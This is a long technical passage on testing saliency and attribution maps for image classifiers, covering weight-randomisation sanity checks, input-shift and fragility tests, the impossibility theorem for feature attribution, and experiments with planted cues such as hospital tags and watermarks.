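If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and recompute the map for the same image.
3. Randomise the layer below as well, and continue until no trained layer remains.
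4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so the paper concluded that both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

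In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the new labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. In an audit, an edge-like map would highlight a hospital tag whether or not the classifier used the tag, because the tag consists mostly of sharp letters.

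With absolute values, integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed maps and the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself remains visible in the map. An investigator should therefore compare the signed scores numerically and not rely on the outline.

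Adebayo and colleagues did not test occluder sweeps. A sweep uses only the network's outputs, so it can't be insensitive to the weights as guided backpropagation is. Its map may still look similar after the weights are randomised, because covering a bright object changes the input more than covering plain sky does.

### Disputes about the randomisation test

The verdict depends on how the investigator measures similarity. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps, $A$ and $B$, patch by patch. It multiplies a factor for their average scores, which is at most 1, by a factor for their patterns:

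$$\text{pattern factor} = \frac{k + 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)}{k + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}$$

Here $k$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, so with variances of 0.04 and $k = 0.0009$, the pattern factor is only 0.01. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore pass with an excellent score.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this point. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient maps do well. Smooth maps may do badly because they are smooth. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed.

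There is also no agreed cut-off for similarity. In their 2022 study of unknown spurious signals, Adebayo and colleagues treated an SSIM above 0.75 as high similarity. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only at 0.99. A method whose maps score 0.9 after randomisation would fail with the 0.75 threshold but pass with the 0.99 threshold.

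Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers should not completely change a faithful map, because much of the network's behaviour remains intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new logits were clearly correlated with the original ones.

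Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose two equal-sized groups of activations feed a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as every activation in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more.

Two tests had given conflicting results, which prompted this analysis. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class score more than plain gradients or integrated gradients did, although they had done worse in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

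Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute similar maps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so both networks may respond to it, and the similarity is not evidence against the method. They built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture paired an object from five relevant ImageNet classes, such as espresso, with an object from five irrelevant ones, such as baboon. A ResNet-18 learned to name the relevant object with about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted only the relevant object for the trained network but both objects for a random one.

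These results weaken the case against guided backpropagation but don't remove it. An audit needs maps that respond to the weights on the images being audited, and guided backpropagation can give nearly the same map for two networks on an ordinary photograph, even though it can respond to the weights when the difference between networks is large.

Two revised tests address the measurement problems. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) average each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomise the network's layers from the bottom up. Averaging made gradient maps look less sensitive to the weights. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

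Their other test drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ from the share $p_i$ in each bin, and measures the relative rise after the whole network becomes random:

$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

A map of a random network should be more disordered, so $q$ should be positive. No method did best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The measure ignores where the scores are, which is a serious gap for an audit. If randomisation moved a bright spot from a tag to a horse without changing the values, $q$ would be zero.

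Later runs of the original test mostly gave similar results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed for patch-level interpretability, and found low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

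For an audit, it is therefore best to randomise every layer, repeat this with several sets of random weights, and treat the result as pass or fail. The test images should include some with more than one prominent object.

### Shifting the input

A map should stay the same if two networks treat every picture identically. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed such a pair. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the bias of each unit in the first layer to cancel it:

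$$x_2 = x_1 + m, \qquad b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m$$

The units then receive $w^{\top}x_2 + b_2 = w^{\top}x_1 + b_1$, so all later activations and outputs are unchanged. In the experiment, one MNIST network took inputs with black encoded as 0 and white as 1, while its twin took inputs with black encoded as −1 and white as 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

A classifier that takes two pixels as input shows what can go wrong. Its score is 3 times the brightness of the stroke pixel plus 2 times the brightness of the background pixel. In the test picture, the stroke is white and the background is black. The table gives the map values for both encodings.

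| Map | Stroke, black = 0 | Background, black = 0 | Stroke, black = −1 | Background, black = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Occluder filled with 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Occluder filled with black | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The experiments of Kindermans and colleagues showed the same pattern for the gradient-based rows. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, behaved like the method it averaged. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gave identical maps when the shift was uniform, but none of the baselines tested worked when the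 shift was a chequered pattern.

These changes may not be errors. In the second encoding, a baseline of 0 is a white picture, so integrated gradients correctly compares the image with a different picture. If the baseline shifts with the image, the difference between the two stays the same, and so does the map. The test is better evidence that the choice of baseline was left unstated than that the formula is faulty.

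An occluder sweep has the same weakness, as the last two rows show. It passes exactly if the investigator defines the fill as a colour in the original picture and applies it before any preprocessing, because the two networks then give identical outputs for every covered image.

### Small changes to the image

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to pictures that people can't see and that altered the map without changing the predicted label. This worked on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a baseline. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes one case where the map for a monarch butterfly moved from the insect to green leaves in the background. Someone auditing the altered picture could report a background shortcut that the original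 map did not show.

A small change to the input can completely change a gradient map while leaving the score the same, because a network's output can curve sharply. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1x_2$, whose gradient is $(10x_2, 10x_1)$. At the point (0.1, 0), the score is 0 and the gradient is (0, 1), so the whole map falls on the second pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.1 to reach (0, 0.1) keeps the score at 0 but changes the gradient to (1, 0), which moves the whole map to the first pixel.

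In this example both maps give the gradient correctly. The mistake is treating the gradient at one point as a description of what the network uses. A fragile map may therefore accurately describe the gradient of a sharply curved function, but it is still a poor guide to what to delete.

Occluder sweeps aren't immune. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight random noise to MNIST digits. The class probability barely moved, but the maps from occlusion and LIME changed dramatically in some cases. If $x'$ is the noisy image, and $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the two images with the occluder at position $k$, the change in the drop has a limit:

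$$|d'_k - d_k| \le |f(x') - f(x)| + |f(x'_k) - f(x_k)|$$

When the output for the uncovered image is stable, a large change in the drop in output must come from the covered images. These differ from the training data, so the classifier's outputs for them may be erratic. A sweep can also appear to change much more than it does when all the drops are tiny and the display stretches them to full brightness. Checking the size of the drops shows whether this has happened.

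For an ordinary audit, the investigator can add weak random noise to copies of an image, keep the copies whose scores hardly move, recompute the maps, and count how many pixels stay in the deletion mask. Searching for the worst possible change is unnecessary. A class average over many images should vary less than a single map. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that developers can also build models that give misleading maps.

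### Comparing maps

Attribution methods often disagree even without noise or tampering. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Rank correlation over a whole map can also hide the disagreement that matters. For $n$ regions whose ranks differ by $d_i$, it is

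$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose two maps rank 49 regions in the same order, except that a tag comes first on one map and 25th on the other. The tag contributes 24² = 576 to the sum of squared rank differences, and the 24 regions that move up one place contribute 24, so $\rho$ is 0.97. Yet deleting the top two regions would remove the tag using one map and leave it using the other. Reporting the overlap between the deletion masks is more useful. As a chance baseline, two random masks that each cover 5% of the image share about 5% of their pixels.

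The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the investigator changed:

| What changed | Likely meaning of a different map |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the mapping method | Too few samples |
| Occluder width, baseline or number of superpixels | The location depends on an arbitrary setting |
| Attribution method | The methods measure different quantities |
| Training seed of the network | The networks may rely on different evidence |

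A plain occlusion sweep involves no random sampling, so rerunning it on the same network gives the same map, although the map depends on the occluder's width and fill. Maps from RISE and LIME also vary with random sampling. Retraining doesn't test the map, because it produces a different network. The maps of Young and colleagues' melanoma classifiers differed, but each could have been right about its own network. An audit of one finished classifier should keep that classifier fixed and vary the settings used to make the map.

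Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that a map reflects the model, because the methods can share a flaw. For the saturated source tag discussed earlier, four of the five methods ranked the horse above the tag, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong region. Comparing a gradient-based map with an occluder sweep is more informative than comparing two gradient-based maps, because a sweep does not fail when the gradient is zero.

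### The impossibility theorem

A map can pass all of these checks and still not support the conclusion an investigator wants to draw. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what certain maps can reveal about a model's behaviour near a given input. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if, as with integrated gradients, its scores add up to the output minus the baseline's average output.
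- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to features. The theorem does not cover the gradient or an occlusion map, because neither is complete.

It also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline's weight lies outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline usually satisfies this. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks generally satisfy this.

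Now suppose the investigator uses only the attribution scores to decide between two descriptions of the model near the image, such as "the output depends on this pixel" and "it does not". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting dependence, over all models that have it, and let specificity be the lowest probability of correctly reporting none. For any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

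A rule with a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%, which is no better than ignoring the map and answering "it depends" at random 80% of the time.

Four one-pixel models show why. In each, the pixel has brightness 0.5 and the baseline is 0 (black). Each model's score is linear between the points in the table. Because there is only one pixel, completeness means the attribution equals the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

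| Model | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of slightly brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Score rises |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Score falls |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

All three local behaviours can produce an attribution of 1. Models A and D behave identically between 0.4 and 0.6, but their attributions differ because they respond differently to a black pixel.

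The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple models and trained networks. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution had the opposite sign to the true slope in 25 to 50% of cases under the baselines they considered. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tried to infer from the scores which pixels the output was sensitive to. On the image datasets, all the methods did about as well as guessing, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover.

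That experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. The results show that a high score for one pixel is poor evidence that small changes to it matter. Blacking out a whole tag is a much larger change, so the results don't show that maps fail to locate tags.

The theorem concerns only complete and linear attribution methods, and inferences drawn from their scores alone. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

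Direct measurement is unaffected. An investigator who wants to know what happens when flat grey replaces a particular corner of these 500 images can replace it and record the outputs. Δ and each drop in an occluder sweep are measurements of this kind. They do not show what a different fill or a slight dimming of the same corner would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many measurements a broader question needs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in a feature, and the investigator wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature varies by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, a simple test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

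$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. When ten pixels are varied together, reaching 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 trials. Direct measurement therefore works best for a few specified interventions, and a map is useful for suggesting which ones to try.

Günther and colleagues obtained a related result that does cover gradients. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the model has small gradients and little curvature, or if the explanation is known to hold throughout a neighbourhood.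 Their framework is for tabular data, and they leave its implications for images to future work. Even so, it gives another reason to check maps on slightly altered images, since finding the same map at many nearby points rules out some sharply curved functions.

### Circular evaluation

Researchers often judge a map by deleting its top-ranked pixels and measuring how far the class score falls. This test is circular in a deletion audit, because the investigator uses the same fall in score both to justify trusting the map and as evidence that the classifier relies on what the map found.

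Suppose map A selects a hospital tag, and blacking out the tag lowers accuracy by 10 points. Map B selects an empty corner where a black square happens to make scans look like another disease, and accuracy falls by 25 points. A deletion test ranks map B higher, and the audit then reports that the model relies on an empty corner for 25 points of accuracy. Missingness bias has inflated both map B's score and Δ. With a blurred fill, the drops might be 9 points for the tag and 1 for the corner, which would reveal the mistake.

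A deletion test is most circular when the map comes from an occluder sweep, because that map already consists of the effects of covering each region. If the sweep and the test use the same images, fill and patch size, covering the top region must produce the largest drop in score, so the result confirms only that the investigator ranked the regions correctly. The same problem affects masks that an algorithm has optimised for deletion.

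A gradient-based map is calculated differently from a deletion test, so deletion adds some independent evidence. In an example from Innani and colleagues, covering a tumour region that Grad-CAM has highlighted makes the prediction worse. This supports the claim that the region influences the output, but it doesn't show that the map's ranking of regions is correct, since an area ranked tenth might have mattered more. The investigator can test the ranking by deleting equally sized areas with high, middle and low scores, using a fill that wasn't used to make or choose the map.

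This comparison still uses deletion to score maps. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests make images partly implausible and that different ways of altering a region give different results. To score a map without deletion, researchers need a network whose cue they already know, and they can get such a network by planting a cue.

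## What tests with planted cues show

In a planted-cue test, experimenters add an artificial mark to the training images of one class, train a network, and check whether its maps reveal the mark. They can also train a second network that does not use the mark and check whether its maps highlight the mark anyway.

### Making sure the network uses the cue

Even if its training images contain a mark, a network may not use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds appeared on different backgrounds. In that test, a correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. But a network trained on the same pictures could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

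Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by reassigning the labels. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it, then add the cue to the images whose new label is a chosen one of the two. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the original picture contains no information about the new label. If a network then classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly, it is almost certainly using the cue, because the probability of guessing that well is below $10^{-43}$.

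Adebayo and colleagues keep the true labels and measure reliance after training. They take images without the cue that the network does not assign to the cue's class, $j$, and add the cue. The spurious score is the share of these images that switch to class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[\hat{y}(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

If adding a hospital tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 360 of 400 such images, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a network spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class. Networks that score between these thresholds belong to neither group, so the results do not cover partial reliance on a cue.

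### Adebayo and colleagues' experiment

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, a cue appeared in only one class. They made maps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using the similarity index SSIM. They defined four measures:

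- The known-cue measure compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a spurious and a normal network give for an image without the cue. A high value means that inspecting such images is unlikely to raise suspicion.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image with the cue. A high value means that the map looks similar whether or not the network relies on the cue.
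- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map of an image containing the cue with the ideal map. A high value means that a sound network seems to rely on the cue.

On their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for the tag.

| Images | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
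|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Bone age | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bone age | False alarm, against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knee | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
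| Knee | False alarm, against ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dog breeds | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds | False alarm, against ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The known-cue scores look encouraging on their own, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible cue the investigator already suspects. To do this, the investigator needs images that contain the cue and must compute the maps for the class linked to it.

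Comparing the first and last rows for each dataset gives a less favourable result. The difference measures how much more a map resembles the ideal map when the network relies on the tag. It is 0.09 to 0.21 for bone age, 0.01 to 0.13 for knees, and −0.05 to 0.07 for dogs. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the sound networks' maps looked more like evidence of a shortcut than the faulty networks' did. SSIM is also higher when two maps are blank in the same places, which may make the differences look smaller than they are.

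Guided backpropagation had the best known-cue scores, but also the highest false-alarm scores. This fits its poor record in weight-randomisation tests.

### Watermarks that the network has no reason to use

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms without using SSIM. They trained networks to separate cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each class, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. The table gives each network's AUROC on test images with the same three arrangements.

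| Watermark in training | Tested: mostly on dogs | Tested: equally on both | Tested: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Equally on both | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network learned the shortcut, since its AUROC fell by 0.133 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The second network's results barely changed.

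Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution score in the watermark's area by the average score in the whole image. They tested integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older gradient-based method. The ratio was typically around 2 for all three kinds of network on images with the watermark, compared with around 1 on the same images without it.

The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2 to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also highlighted the watermark.

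The ratio was highest for the networks that had never trained with watermarks. Their AUROC fell when watermarks appeared in the test images, so the unfamiliar mark probably affected their outputs, and some of these cases may not be false alarms. The networks trained with an equally distributed watermark are better evidence of false alarms, because adding the mark hardly affected their performance. Even these networks may need to process the watermark to ignore it, for example by compensating for the brightness it adds.

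Clark and colleagues used absolute scores, which do not show whether the watermark supported "dog" or "cat". Signed scores might distinguish the networks better. Their result shows that a bright watermark on a map of absolute scores is very weak evidence of a shortcut.

They also question whether LRP's discovery of the source tags in horse pictures shows that it can detect shortcuts, because the tags were conspicuous as well as informative. The conclusion about the horse classifier is still sound, because removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere tested that conclusion without relying on the map.

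An investigator can guard against this kind of false alarm by comparing a map with simple alternatives such as an edge filter. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studied classifiers that detect AI-generated product photographs, accepts a map as an explanation only if it outperforms the best trivial alternative by a margin whose lower bound is above zero. It did not demonstrate a faithful explanation by this standard.

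### How the kind of cue affects the result

Zhou and colleagues used reassigned labels to test 100 networks, each trained on two similar bird species and one of five image changes. These were a blurred edge, a darker centre, a colour-shifted stripe, a noisy stripe and a watermark. In 70% of the runs, the network reached more than 95% accuracy, so it must have relied almost entirely on the changed region. They measured the share of the total attribution in that region, $R$:

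$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

A correct map should have a share close to 100%. A random map's share would equal the region's share of the image area.

None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The maps often marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though its absence was the evidence for the other class. SHAP found watermarks more easily when they were more visible. This is a drawback for an audit, because investigators most need help with cues that are hard to see.

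In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted cues in chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. The cues were a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. They varied how many of the positive training images had the cue, then measured what share of the cue's pixels were among the 10% that the attribution map scored highest. A random map would score about 0.1.

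Their version of SHAP covers patches of the image, so its results are more relevant to an occluder sweep than those of gradient methods. It found the tags very well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues explain that a patch can cover a small tag completely, while a long thin line is harder to cover. An occluder has the same problem with a cue larger than itself.

Attri-Net, a classifier that makes its predictions from its own maps, gave the most balanced results, but an investigator can't apply it to an existing network. For standard networks, Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP. Gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the cue.

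That last comparison needs care because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the cue. The cue influenced the network's output on those images even if the network had trained without it, so a faithful map should mark the cue.

A cue's frequency matters too. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to separate horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They used a segmentation model to find named parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and averaged the LRP scores for each part. A watermark therefore counted as the same item wherever it appeared, so the method can handle tags that change position, which a pixel-by-pixel average cannot.

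The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so the maps revealed partial reliance at a lower share than the accuracy test did. All the networks were tested on the same watermarked images, so the mark's visibility alone can't explain why its rank rose with the training share. This result is more favourable than the one Clark and colleagues obtained, possibly because they also put the watermark on some cats, whereas here only zebras had it.

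The method found the watermark only because Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in the list of parts to look for. To find an unknown cue, an investigator would need a segmentation that separates the cue from its surroundings without being given its name. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation on their planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

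### When the inspected images do not contain the cue

Adebayo and colleagues represent an unknown cue with the cause-for-concern measure, which assumes that the investigator doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. In a real audit, the cue is often visible in the images being inspected. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, so someone who inspected 50 of them would probably have seen about ten tags. The measure therefore covers only one way a cue can be unknown, and a particularly difficult one.

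The scores also give limited support to the conclusion that the maps fail in this case. A high score would mean that faulty and sound networks produce similar maps. For gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the scores for the tag are only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on the paper's own scale. Only the guided backpropagation scores, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly support the conclusion.

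Low similarity does not show that the maps would reveal the problem either. Two sound networks trained from different random seeds might also give dissimilar maps, so a score of 0.35 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar those maps are. An investigator who has only the audited network also has no sound network's map to compare against.

A test in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows that a map can point to a cue that is absent from the image. Birchfield trained a small network to separate cats from automobiles, using 300 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. Birchfield then trained a second network on the same pictures, with a 5×5 white square in the top left corner of every automobile.

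| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, marked images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% | −3.0 points |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% | +35.0 points |

The large Δ confirms that the second network relied on the square. Birchfield then counted how often the highest point of each map fell inside the 25 pixels (2.4% of the image) where the square had been.

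| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 56% | 92% |

Unlike the maps in Clark and colleagues' test, these maps did not peak on a conspicuous mark that the network had never learned. On clean images they peaked in an empty corner, perhaps because a network that has learned the square can also treat an empty corner as evidence for "cat". Even an investigator who did not know about the square would have good reason to look into why many maps peaked there.

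Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy method when the cue is absent. This may not hold more widely, because the experiment compared only two small networks and the conditions were very favourable, with the square always in the same place and present in every automobile training picture. If its position had varied, no one corner would have shown that it was absent.

### Information that people may not see

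Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a planted cue, even if a person would not notice it. Their procedure replaces the human investigator with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not.
2. Compute explanations for 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from a single explanation.
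3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, using new images.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it did no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, an ideal classifier's loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(\text{explanations from reliant networks},\ \text{explanations from clean networks})$$

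If the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations, the divergence is 0 and the loss is 1 bit. If their explanations never overlap, the divergence is 1 and the loss is 0. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because real classifiers were not good enough for the loss to give a reliable estimate.

One study planted a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image in two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. It compared attribution maps from integrated gradients with a method that finds influential training images and one that extracts concepts, such as shape, from the network's internal features.

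| Dataset | Cue | Maps, all images | Maps, other classes without the cue | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
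| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Influential images did best on dSprites, attribution maps did best on 3dshapes, and concepts usually did worst. On 3dshapes, a single map almost always revealed whether a network relied on the cue, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person would see no obvious signal in those maps.

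These results show that the maps contain information, but an auditor could not easily use it. The classifier learned from the labelled maps of 140 networks, half of which relied on the same planted cue. Someone auditing one finished network has no such examples, and can't create them without first guessing the cue. The classifier may also have detected another effect of training on altered images. Its near-perfect accuracy on unrelated classes makes this plausible, because a general change in the strength or texture of the gradients would be enough to tell the networks apart.

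Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM-based measures. They created artificial maps for which the right answer was known and replaced some of them with noise. On the known-cue measure, noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000. On the other two measures, noise scored 0.996 on both, while perfect maps scored 0.991 and 0.990. Their own score clearly separated noise (51.2%) from perfect maps (82.3%).

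The high scores for noise are surprising, because SSIM is usually close to zero for unrelated noise. The scaling of the maps may explain them. If the maps' variances are only 0.00001, the constant $k$ of 0.0009 dominates SSIM's pattern factor, which is then 0.0009/0.00092, or 0.98, even for two unrelated maps. Adebayo and colleagues' scores range from 0.13 to 0.88, so the constant did not dominate them in this way. Readers can therefore interpret an SSIM score only if the investigator also reports the score for random maps prepared in the same way.

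### Blurred backgrounds

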